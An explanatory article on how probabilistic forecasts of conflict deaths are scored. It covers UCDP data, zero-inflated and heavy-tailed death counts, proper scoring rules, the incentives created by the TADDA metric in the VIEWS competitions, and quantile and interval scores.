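# Scoring and calibrating probabilistic forecasts of conflict deaths

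## What is being forecast: death counts with many zeros and a few huge values

Conflict forecasting estimates how much armed violence will occur in a country or district in the coming months. Governments and bodies such as the United Nations use these estimates in early-warning systems, sometimes to prevent an escalation but more often to prepare for its consequences. Most forecasters have issued one number per place, but some now issue a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible number of deaths, so that users can see a small risk of catastrophe as well as the most likely outcome. A scoring rule is a formula that evaluates such a forecast by computing a single score from the distribution and the number of deaths that followed. In conflict forecasting, lower scores are usually better.

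Forecasts of conflict deaths are hard to score because most places record no deaths in most months, while a few months bring thousands. Much of the evidence on how scoring rules perform on such data comes from the Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), a forecasting project led by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). VIEWS launched a public prediction challenge in 2023.

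### What the Uppsala data record

The VIEWS forecasters predict figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which builds its counts from individual events. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor uses armed force against another organised actor or against civilians, causing at least one direct death at a specific place and date. UCDP's coders give each event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths, and the forecasters try to predict the best estimate. *The underreported death toll of wars*, which draws on a survey of those coders, treats the recorded figures as tending to be too low.

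UCDP sorts the violence into three types. In state-based conflict, at least one warring party is a government. In non-state conflict, organised groups fight each other and none of them is a government. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or a formally organised group. Civilians who die in crossfire or in the bombing of a city count as battle-related deaths, not as victims of one-sided violence.

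According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025. PRIO's *Conflict trends*, an overview of the same data, gives a figure of more than 255,000. One-sided violence accounted for about 76,500 of Uppsala's total and non-state conflict for about 14,500, which leaves roughly 153,600 for state-based conflict. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths, or 62% of all battle-related deaths. The VIEWS challenge covers only state-based deaths, so its forecasts exclude massacres of civilians such as those at El Fasher in Sudan in 2025.

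### Two units and their zeros

VIEWS forecasts conflict deaths for two units, the country-month and the grid-cell-month. A country-month is one country in one month. A grid-cell-month is one cell of a standard world grid in one month. Each cell measures half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, about 55 by 55 km near the equator. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell-months have no deaths.

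The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, gives far smaller shares of zeros than those. If the mean is $m$, the Poisson probability of zero is $e^{-m}$. The challenge's simplest benchmark forecasts zero deaths everywhere with certainty, so its average error equals the mean number of deaths, which was 56.84 per country-month in 2018–2023. A Poisson distribution with that mean would produce about two zeros in $10^{25}$ country-months. For grid cells, the mean was 0.45 deaths, and the Poisson share of zeros would be 64%.

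Statisticians call such data zero-inflated. Several teams in the challenge used a hurdle model, which estimates the chance of any death and then, separately, the number of deaths when there is at least one. Others used the negative binomial distribution, whose variance, unlike the Poisson's, can far exceed its mean. It can produce 87% zeros without a separate stage for them.

The average number of deaths per country-month varies a lot between years. It was 23 in 2019 and 121 in 2022. Ethiopia and Ukraine accounted for nine of the ten deadliest country-months in the six years.

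### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are rare but not negligible. In the form that matters most for conflict, the chance of exceeding $x$ falls roughly as a power of $x$:

$$P(X > x) \approx C\,x^{-a}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $a$ is the tail exponent. A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold multiplies the chance of exceeding it by 0.35 if $a$ is 1.5 and by 0.71 if $a$ is 0.5.

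The exponent $a$ also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. The mean of a quantity that cannot be negative equals the area under the curve $P(X > x)$, and the area under $x^{-a}$ out to infinity is finite only if $a$ is above 1. The variance depends on the area under $x \cdot P(X > x)$, which is finite only if $a$ is above 2. When the mean is infinite, the sample average never settles, because sooner or later a new observation outweighs all the earlier ones together. For a fixed forecast, the expected error in deaths is finite only if $a$ is above 1, and the expected squared error only if $a$ is above 2.

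The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow such a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested the idea with modern methods on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Three quarters of them killed fewer than 26,625 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. The power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, but the smaller wars departed from it somewhat. Clauset notes that if Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average of 1.7 metres, 180 million people would stand 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

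Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimated a similar exponent from 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Taken literally, their estimate implies an infinite mean, which they point out is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. They therefore redid the estimate with world population as an upper limit. The resulting mean was finite but at least 1.6 times the average of the recorded conflicts, so the sample average is still unreliable.

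Single attacks have a lighter tail than whole wars. *Common ecology quantifies human insurgency* (Bohorquez, Gourley and Dixon, 2009) studied the number of people killed per attack in nine modern wars. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) extended the work to 273 conflicts in the UCDP data and found the same typical exponent, with a wide spread. The studies publish different parameters, which the table converts to $a$ by subtracting one from the exponent of the density or dividing one by the "shape parameter" of extreme value theory.

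| Study | What it measures | Published parameter | Tail exponent $a$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Battle deaths per interstate war | Density exponent 1.53 | 0.53 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Casualties per conflict | Shape parameter 1.50 | 0.67 | Infinite without the population cap | Infinite without the population cap |
| Bohorquez and colleagues | Deaths per attack, nine wars | Density exponent about 2.5 | 1.5 | Finite | Infinite |
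| Spagat and colleagues | Deaths per event, 273 conflicts | Density exponent 2.5 (95% of conflicts between 1.6 and 4.0) | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.0) | Finite in the typical conflict | Infinite in the typical conflict |

How closely conflict deaths follow a power law is debatable. The obvious alternative is the lognormal distribution, which is strongly skewed but has a finite mean and variance. Spagat and colleagues compared the two on conflicts not used to fit them, and the power law gave narrower prediction ranges with little or no loss of accuracy. But *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics*, a study of Colombia, finds that the exponent differs between parts of the same war, and *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* describes those two countries' data as at best a very noisy version of an approximate power law.

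These exponents describe whole wars or single attacks, but a country-month total is the sum of one month's attacks. If the number of attacks per month varied only mildly, the monthly total would have the same exponent as single attacks, because the largest term dominates a heavy-tailed sum. But a full-scale invasion involves far more attacks per month than a low-level insurgency, and this variation can make the monthly tail heavier. Pooling countries with different exponents has a similar effect, because the smallest exponent determines the far end of the tail. On the other hand, a monthly total excludes the deaths accumulated over years that make whole wars so large. The monthly exponent could be near 1.5 or well below it, and forecasters would have to estimate it from monthly data.

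### Why the mean misleads

Even when the mean is finite, it is a poor summary. Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts that they say both have a mean of 1.2. The first gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths. The second gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one death, so its mean is actually 0.6. If the second forecast instead gave a 60% chance of two deaths, both means would be 1.2.

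Both places have a mean of 1.2 deaths, but a relief agency would treat them very differently. The first will almost certainly be quiet but might have a massacre, while the second will probably have a minor incident and nothing worse. The variance is about 143 for the first and about 1 for the second. The median is arguably a worse summary than the mean, because it is zero for the place at risk of 120 deaths and two for the place where two is the maximum.

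A more extreme case makes the differences between scoring rules easier to see. Suppose that in any given month a place has a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 99% chance of none. That toll is high but plausible, since the war in Ukraine averaged nearly 8,000 deaths a month in 2025. A truthful forecaster knows and reports these probabilities, while a rival issues the always-zero forecast. The true mean is 100 deaths, a number that never occurs. The always-zero forecast is exactly right in 99 months out of 100 on average, and if the months are independent, it has a 48% chance of being right every month for six years.

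### The forms a forecast can take

A full distribution is the most complete form of forecast, but few forecasting models produce one as a formula. Many instead produce samples, which are random draws from the predictive distribution, and the frequency of each value among the draws approximates its probability. A forecaster can also report quantiles. The 95% quantile is the smallest number for which the probability of that many deaths or fewer is at least 95%. Two quantiles make an interval, so the central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

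| Form of report | Truthful forecaster | Always-zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 99% on 0, 1% on 10,000 | 100% on 0 |
| 1,000 samples | About 990 zeros and ten values of 10,000 | 1,000 zeros |
| 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Central 90% interval | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 99.5% quantile | 10,000 | 0 |
| Mean | 100 | 0 |

The two forecasters report the same numbers in the third and fourth rows, so no scoring rule that uses only those numbers can separate them. A large enough set of samples preserves the difference. The truthful forecaster has an 86% chance of drawing only zeros in 15 draws, but a chance of about four in 100,000 in 1,000 draws.

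### The VIEWS challenge

In the preprint *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) asked teams to submit forecasts as samples, with between 15 and 1,000 draws per unit and month. Teams could also send a single number, which the organisers turned into samples from a Poisson distribution with that number as its mean. They warned that this probably understates the uncertainty. The understatement would be severe in the running example, because a Poisson distribution with mean 100 puts nearly all its probability between 70 and 130 deaths and practically none on either outcome that can happen.

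Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions, some for country-months worldwide, some for grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, and some for both. Their methods ranged from quantiles of each country's recent history to transformer networks and models that used news topics as inputs. All forecast the number of deaths, whereas an earlier VIEWS competition used its logarithm.

Each team forecast seven separate years. Six were the calendar years 2018 to 2023, for which the models could use data only up to October of the year before. The seventh was the true future, July 2024 to June 2025, with data up to April 2024 and a submission deadline in late June. Every forecast was therefore made three to 14 months ahead. The true future is the stricter test, because the deaths of 2018–2023 were already on record when the teams finished their models. According to the preprint, Bodentien and Rüter chose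 their entry's settings by minimising its score in the test set. But a single year holds few large escalations, and a scoring committee of forecasters and practitioners planned to weight the two periods roughly equally.

The organisers also supplied benchmark forecasts. Besides the always-zero forecast, one used the last observed month's death count as the mean of a Poisson distribution, and another drew at random from 20 years of global records. They later added a benchmark that uses a country's last 12 monthly counts as its predictive distribution, and a version for grid cells that includes the neighbouring cells.

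The main ranking uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the gap, in deaths, between the whole predictive distribution and the outcome. There are also two secondary metrics. The log score is computed on 11 ranges of deaths and depends on the probability given to the range containing the outcome. The mean interval score (MIS) scores the central 90% interval by its width and by how far outcomes fall outside it.

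## Proper scoring rules and the incentives a score creates

A team that knows the metric in advance can tune its forecasts to it, as Bodentien and Rüter did in the VIEWS challenge. This does no harm if the team gets its best average score by reporting the distribution it believes. Under some plausible metrics, however, a team can score better by reporting a different forecast, which for conflict data is usually close to zero.

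### The definition

Write $S(P, y)$ for the score of a predictive distribution $P$ when the outcome is $y$. Suppose a forecaster believes that deaths follow the distribution $Q$ but reports $P$. The score she expects is the average over all outcomes, weighted by the probabilities in $Q$:

$$S(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}[S(P,Y)]$$

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review of the theory, call a rule proper if

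$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Under a proper rule, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the inequality the other way round because higher scores are better in their convention.

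The inequality also applies when $Q$ is the distribution that generates the deaths, rather than a forecaster's belief. In that case, the true distribution has the best average score in the long run, so evaluators can use proper rules to compare models as well as to encourage honest forecasts.

The simplest case is a yes/no event, such as whether a country will have any conflict deaths next month. The forecast is a probability $p$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed the score $(p-y)^2$ so that a dishonest forecaster could not game the evaluation. If the true probability is $q$, the expected Brier score is

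$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when $p = q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

A linear score, $|p-y|$, looks just as sensible. It equals one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. But its expected value is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + (1-2q)p,$$

which is a straight line in $p$. If $q$ is below one half, the line slopes upward and the best report is 0. If $q$ is above one half, the best report is 1. The linear score is therefore improper, and a forecaster who wants to do well under it has to exaggerate.

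In the running example, a place has a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and otherwise has none. For the event "any deaths", the truthful forecaster reports 0.01 and has an expected linear score of 0.0198, while the always-zero forecast has 0.0100, so the forecast that ignores the risk looks about twice as good. Under the Brier score, the truthful forecaster does better, but only slightly, with 0.0099 against 0.0100. Propriety guarantees the order of the two forecasts but not the size of the gap, which can be tiny for rare events.

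The same problem arises when forecasts are whole distributions. Gneiting and Raftery consider a score equal to the forecast's probability density at the outcome. They show that when outcomes follow a bell curve, a forecast that puts all its probability in a narrow block around the peak scores better on average than the bell curve itself. The distribution of conflict deaths peaks at zero, so this kind of score favours forecasts with too much probability there.

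An average of proper scores is still proper, but a ratio of scores may not be. Forecasters often report skill, the share by which a forecast improves on a reference forecast's average score. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when based on a proper score. The reference's score also depends on the outcomes, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. At least for the Brier score, the benefit of exploiting this becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Evaluating only the months in which people died also reweights the outcomes, toward large death tolls.

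### Forecasts of a single number

Many conflict forecasts are still single numbers. Gneiting (2009) extends the idea of propriety to them in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. He calls a score consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as its mean, if reporting that feature always gives the best expected score.

Squared error is consistent for the mean. If $\mu$ is the mean of $Y$, the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is

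$$\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mu)^2,$$

and the forecaster can reduce only the second term. Absolute error is consistent for the median. Raising $x$ slightly increases the error for every outcome at or below $x$ and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above, so raising $x$ pays only until half the probability lies at or below it. Quantile loss charges forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high at different rates, which moves the balance point from the median to another quantile.

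The choice of score can greatly change which number a forecaster should report for conflict deaths, because their distribution is skewed and its mean and median differ. For a symmetric distribution the mean and median coincide, and the choice hardly matters. The table gives the best single number for the running example under four scores. The last score adds 1 to both the forecast and the outcome, so that zeros have a logarithm, and then squares the difference between their logarithms.

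| Score | What the forecaster should report | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 100 |
| Absolute error | Median | 0 |
| Quantile loss at the 99.5% level | 99.5% quantile | 10,000 |
| Squared log error | Mean of the logarithms, converted back to deaths | 0.1 |

All four answers come from the same correct distribution. Reporting its mean of 100 gives an expected absolute error of 198, while reporting zero gives 100. The mean has a lower expected squared error than zero, but only slightly, at 990,000 compared with 1,000,000.

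Gneiting demonstrates the danger with a simulation of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knows the process and reports the true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" reports 0.05 every day. The statistician has a lower squared error than the pessimist (5.07 versus 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 versus 0.96). Her absolute error is higher because she reports the mean; a forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median gets 0.86. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either announce the score beforehand or name the feature, such as the mean or median, that forecasters should report. An evaluator who asks for a "best prediction" and then picks an error measure may be ranking forecasters by how they interpreted the question.

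A consistent score for a single number, such as the mean or median, is also a proper rule for distributions when it is applied to that number computed from each distribution. But the rule is not strictly proper, because different distributions can have the same mean or median. For example, the truthful and always-zero forecasts have the same median, so they always get the same absolute error.

The VIEWS team had these difficulties with its own forecasts. In the talk *Prediction of armed conflict*, Hegre (2023) described a country that has 49 months without deaths and then 1,000 deaths in the fiftieth. A model whose inputs never change must forecast the same number every month, and Hegre compared forecasts of 0, 0.15, 20 and 1,000. A forecast of 20 gives the right total over the whole period, and 0.15 is the average logarithm converted back to deaths. His setup implies the following averages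 over the 50 months.

| Forecast for every month | Average squared error | Average squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 19,994 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 19,600 | 9.38 |
| 1,000 | 980,000 | 46.8 |

Under squared error, a forecast of 20 deaths a month scores best, but its error is only 2% lower than that of a forecast of zero. Under squared log error, 0.15 scores best, and the error for 20 is about ten times the error for zero. A model that predicts seven or eight deaths over the 50 months therefore scores much better than one that predicts the correct total of 1,000. If the evaluator instead adds up the deaths over all 50 months before taking logarithms, 20 scores best again. At the time, VIEWS was using squared log error per country-month to choose the weights of its combined forecast, which Hegre said was not such a good idea. He suggested that the best forecast for this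 country might be a 98% chance of zero deaths and a 2% chance of 1,000, rather than a single number.

### TADDA and the first VIEWS competition

The clearest case of a score with unintended incentives comes from the first VIEWS competition, which drew 15 teams in 2020. According to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022), existing systems could tell where conflict was likely to recur but tended to miss sharp rises and falls. The organisers therefore asked for the change in deaths, on a logarithmic scale:

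$$Y_{t,s} = \ln(X_t + 1) - \ln(X_{t-s} + 1)$$

Here $X_t$ is the number of deaths in month $t$, and $s$ is the number of months ahead, from two to seven. A value of zero means no change. A rise from 100 deaths to 270 gives about 1, and so does a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. The teams submitted single numbers for African countries and grid cells, for the future (October 2020 to March 2021) and for a test period (2017 to 2019). The organisers had announced mean squared error as the main metric, and many teams optimised their models for it.

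Squared error ignores direction. If a team forecasts +0.5, it gets the same score whether the outcome is +1.5 or −0.5, although the first is an escalation and the second a de-escalation. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, argue that evaluators should distinguish accuracy in direction from accuracy in location or magnitude. The VIEWS team designed a new metric for this purpose, the Targeted Absolute Distance with Direction Augmentation (TADDA). For a forecast $\hat{y}$ and an outcome $y$, its main version is

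$$\mathrm{TADDA} = |\hat{y}-y| + a.$$

The first part is the absolute error. The second, $a$, is a penalty for forecasting a rise when deaths fall, or a fall when they rise. It equals $|\hat{y}|-\epsilon$ if the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a band from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and zero otherwise.

The organisers set the tolerance $\epsilon$ at 0.048, a change of about 5%. If a team forecasts +0.5 and the outcome is −0.5, its score is 1 for the distance plus a penalty of 0.452 for the wrong direction. A forecast of no change scores 0.5 for the same outcome and never incurs the direction penalty, because it lies within the tolerance.

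In both periods, no submitted country-month model beat a forecast of no change everywhere. At least one grid-cell model did for October 2020, but none did in the test period.

Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, worked out which forecast gives the best expected TADDA. Let $\pi_+$ be the forecaster's probability of a rise above the tolerance and $\pi_-$ her probability of a fall below it. If neither exceeds one half, she should report her median, which then lies inside the tolerance band. If $\pi_+$ is above one half but no more than $(1+\pi_-)/2$, she should report exactly 0.048, the upper edge of the band, however large the rise might be. If $\pi_+$ is higher still, she should forecast a larger rise, equal to the quantile at level $(1-\pi_-)/2$, which is usually below her median. The rule for falls is the mirror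 image.

Suppose a country has a 60% chance of a change of +1 and a 40% chance of −1. The mean is 0.2 and the median is 1. The threshold is 0.7, so the forecaster should report 0.048.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected TADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.048 (edge of the band) | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.2 (mean) | 0.960 | 0.960 | 1.021 |
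| 1 (median) | 1.600 | 0.800 | 1.181 |

Under TADDA, a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities and reports the mean, the best forecast under squared error, scores worse than a forecast of no change. So does a forecaster who reports the median. The penalty meant to encourage forecasts in the right direction makes it risky to forecast a change in either direction.

To see whether this mattered in practice, Bracher and colleagues built a simple model for the test period. It takes a country's last nine monthly death counts and treats each as equally likely to recur. They used it to derive two sets of forecasts for African countries, one using the mean and the other using the value with the best expected TADDA score. They compared the two sets with a forecast of no change and with the VIEWS ensemble, a weighted average of the submitted models. They averaged the scores over the six lead times.

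| Forecast, 2017–2019 | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Simple model, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, tuned to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The ensemble ranks first under squared error and last under TADDA. On TADDA, it scored worse than the no-change forecast at every lead time, though by only 0.002 at six months ahead. Once Bracher and colleagues tuned the simple model to TADDA, it beat the no-change forecast at every lead time using only nine past death counts. Its advantage came largely from cautious forecasts. The observed change was exactly zero in 72% of cases, and the tuned forecast was zero in 79%, compared with 64% for the mean.

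The competition's independent scoring committee had already objected that TADDA would favour a model that predicted almost no change anywhere, and it ranked the entries for accuracy by squared error instead. Felix Ettensperger's model won for countries and Vito D'Orazio and Yu Lin's for grid cells. The committee also wrote that no model could beat a no-change forecast under the organisers' version of TADDA, but the tuned model did. Bracher and colleagues found that even the untuned mean of the last three to seven months did slightly better than no change. The stronger objection is that the number TADDA elicits has no obvious use. A relief agency might want the expected death toll or a bad-case quantile, but probably not a median shifted toward a 5% band.

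The organisers also introduced a second version of TADDA, which penalises a forecast of no change when deaths do rise or fall. Bracher and colleagues show that this version still distorts forecasts. If a forecaster's probability of a rise, $\pi_+$, is more than two thirds, she should report her quantile at level $\pi_+/2$, which is her 40% quantile when $\pi_+$ is 80%. After the competition, Vesco and colleagues suggested that metrics such as TADDA could be used to train models, but a model trained on the original version would also learn to predict too little change.

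Bracher and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first is to score the size of the change with squared or absolute error and to score the probability of a rise separately with the Brier score. The second is to collect whole distributions, so that nobody has to choose between the mean and the median. Hegre and colleagues did this in the 2023/24 challenge.

### Why proper rules can disagree

Collecting distributions and scoring them with a proper rule removes the incentive to misreport, but it does not produce a unique ranking. A proper rule guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score, and no conflict model is exactly true. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable.

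The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, but they can rank two wrong forecasts of a yes/no event in opposite orders. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose the true probability of a massacre is 1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 3%. On average, the 0.1% forecast gets the better Brier score and the 3% forecast gets the better log score.

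| Forecast probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (true) | 0.00990 | 0.0560 |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.0701 |
| 3% | 0.01030 | 0.0652 |

If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 1% has the best expected score under both rules, but the Brier score ranks 0.1% ahead of 3% and the log score ranks 3% ahead of 0.1%. The Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true probability, which is 0.9 percentage points for the 0.1% forecast and 2 for the 3% forecast. The log score depends more on the ratio, and 0.1% is too low by a factor of ten while 3% is too high by a factor of three.

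Which ranking is more useful depends on the decisions people base on the forecasts. Suppose an agency can send supplies in advance at a cost, and would suffer a larger loss if a massacre happened without them. It should act when the probability exceeds the ratio of the cost to the loss. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper score for a yes/no event adds up the harm from wrong decisions over all possible ratios, with weights that differ between scores. The Brier score weights all ratios equally. The log score gives a ratio $c$ the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. The forecast of 0.1% misleads agencies with ratios between 0.1% and 1%, and the forecast of 3% misleads those between 1% and 3%. The second range is wider, but the log score puts more weight on the first. For an agency whose precautions are cheap relative to its possible loss, the log score's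 ranking is probably the better guide.

Scores for single numbers can disagree in the same way, even when they are consistent for the same feature. Squared error is one of many scores consistent for the mean. Another that Gneiting lists, for positive quantities, is

$$S(x,y) = y\ln\frac{y}{x} - y + x,$$

where the first term is zero if no one dies. In the running example, where the true mean is 100, consider forecasts of 10 and 250. Squared error favours 10, because it is closer to 100. The other score favours 250, because 250 is too high by a factor of 2.5 while 10 is too low by a factor of ten.

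Two forecasts can keep the same ranking under every consistent score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every consistent score for a quantile is a weighted mixture of simple elementary scores, one for each threshold, and that the same is true of expectiles, a family of features that includes the mean. A forecast that is better under every elementary score is therefore better under every consistent score. The paper also cites a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that this happens when two forecasters use their information perfectly and one has all the other's information plus more. A model that made perfect use of both news reports and past deaths would therefore score at least as well, in expectation, as one that made perfect use of past deaths alone. Real conflict models use their inputs imperfectly, and each often has data that the others lack, so their ranking can depend on the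 score used.

Proper scoring rules are also a weak test of the far tail. Waghmare and Ziegel report a theorem that, under mild conditions, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible, whatever the true distribution. For example, mixing a tiny share of a much heavier-tailed distribution into the true one barely changes the expected score, but the added part eventually determines the probability of the largest death tolls. A nearly perfect average score therefore does not prove that a forecaster has the right tail exponent.

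## Quantile loss and interval scores

Evaluators can score just a few quantiles of a team's submitted distribution instead of the whole distribution. Epidemiologists often do this, as does the VIEWS challenge in one of its secondary metrics, the mean interval score. These scores are all combinations of quantile losses. They are easy to compute and explain, but on conflict data they can miss rare events completely.

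### Quantile loss

Let $t$ be a level between 0 and 1, $x$ the forecast and $y$ the number of deaths. The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is

$$QL_t(x,y) = \begin{cases} t\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-t)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x. \end{cases}$$

At level 0.95, the quantile loss is 0.95 times the absolute error when the forecast is too low and 0.05 times the absolute error when it is too high. At level 0.5, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

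To find the best forecast, suppose a forecaster considers raising her number from $x$ to $x+1$. If $x$ or fewer people die, her loss goes up by $1-t$. If more than $x$ die, it goes down by $t$. With $F(x)$ for the probability of $x$ deaths or fewer, the expected change is

$$(1-t)\,F(x) - t\,(1-F(x)) = F(x) - t.$$

Raising the forecast $x$ therefore lowers the expected loss as long as $F(x)$ is below $t$. The best forecast is the smallest $x$ for which $F(x)$ is at least $t$, which is the $t$-quantile.

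The table gives the loss at level 0.95 for a place where either nobody dies or 10,000 people do.

| Forecast | Loss if nobody dies | Loss if 10,000 die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,500 |
| 500 | 25 | 9,025 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 |

The loss for a forecast of 500 is 25 higher than for a forecast of zero in a quiet month and 475 lower in a deadly one. If the chance of the deadly month is $p$, the higher forecast is better only when $475p$ exceeds $25(1-p)$, which means $p$ is above 5%. This threshold does not depend on the size of the possible massacre. In the running example the chance is 1%, so the best forecast is zero, with an expected loss of 95, compared with 115 for a forecast of 500.

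*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* shows that quantile loss adds up the penalties for wrong warnings over all thresholds. A forecast of 500 deaths amounts to 500 warnings that the toll will exceed 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 499. At level 0.95, each false alarm adds 0.05 to the loss and each missed warning adds 0.95. If nobody dies, all 500 warnings are false alarms and the loss is 25. Level 0.95 thus suits an agency whose precautions cost 5% of the damage they would prevent. If precautions cost only 0.1% of the damage, the agency needs the 0.999 quantile.

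Counts add a complication, because a quantile may not be a single number. If $F(x)$ equals $t$ exactly, raising the forecast by one changes nothing on average. In the running example $F(x)$ is 0.99 for every number from 0 to 9,999, so at level 0.99 every forecast between 0 and 10,000 has the same expected loss:

$$0.99 \times 0.01x + 0.01 \times 0.99\,(10{,}000-x) = 99.$$

Gneiting defines a quantile as any number that meets the condition, whereas the usual convention picks the smallest, here zero. Forecasts of zero and 10,000 are equally good, but their losses fall in different months. Forecasting zero gives no loss in quiet months and a loss of 9,900 in the deadly one, while forecasting 10,000 gives a loss of 100 in every quiet month and none in the deadly one. The best forecast also changes from zero to 10,000 if the true risk is 1.1% rather than 0.9%, a difference that forecasters cannot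 detect with a few decades of data on one place.

### From two quantiles to an interval score

A central interval at level $1-a$ runs from a lower limit $l$, the $a/2$ quantile, to an upper limit $u$, the $1-a/2$ quantile. Its interval score is

$$IS_a = (u-l) + \frac{2}{a}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{a}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width of the interval and the other two are penalties for an outcome outside it. For a 90% interval $a$ is 0.1, so each death beyond the upper limit costs 20.

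The score equals $2/a$ times the sum of the quantile losses of the two limits. If the outcome lies inside the interval, the losses are $\frac{a}{2}(y-l)$ and $\frac{a}{2}(u-y)$. They add up to $\frac{a}{2}(u-l)$, and multiplying by $2/a$ gives the width. If the outcome is above $u$, the sum is

$$\frac{a}{2}(y-l) + \left(1-\frac{a}{2}\right)(y-u) = \frac{a}{2}(u-l) + (y-u),$$

and multiplying by $2/a$ gives the width plus the penalty. The case below $l$ is the mirror image. Since each quantile loss is lowest on average at the right quantile, the interval score is proper.

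For most conflict forecasts the lower limit has no influence on the ranking. Whenever the chance of no deaths is at least 5%, the 5% quantile is zero, and the 90% interval score reduces to

$$IS_{0.1} = y + 20\,QL_{0.95}(u,y).$$

The first term is the same for every forecaster with a lower limit of zero, so the score tests only the 95% quantile, except in countries at war, where the 5% quantile may be well above zero. An always-zero forecast scores 20 times the number of deaths, so its mean interval score in the challenge, 1,136.80 per country-month, is 20 times its average error of 56.84.

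The interval score also does not depend on how the probability is spread within the interval. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns a 90% chance to no deaths and a 10% chance to 101. Its 90% interval is 0 to 101, and it scores 101 whether nobody dies or 101 people do. A forecast that gave each outcome a 50% chance would have the same interval and the same scores.

A central interval is arguably an odd choice for data with many zeros. Suppose a place has a 92% chance of no deaths and an 8% chance of 50. The shortest interval with at least 90% probability is 0 to 0. The central 90% interval is 0 to 50, because it allows at most 5% of the probability above its upper end, even though no outcome can fall below zero. But Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, in practically relevant settings, no score makes the shortest interval the best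 report. For central intervals, they find that the interval score is the only one that meets some further desirable conditions.

### The weighted interval score

A single interval gives little information about the rest of the distribution, so epidemiologists combine several. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths in the United States, asked teams for 23 quantiles, at levels 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99, which give a median and 11 central intervals. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains that this format works whatever the size of the outbreak, whereas a log score on fixed ranges requires agreeing on sensible ranges in advance.

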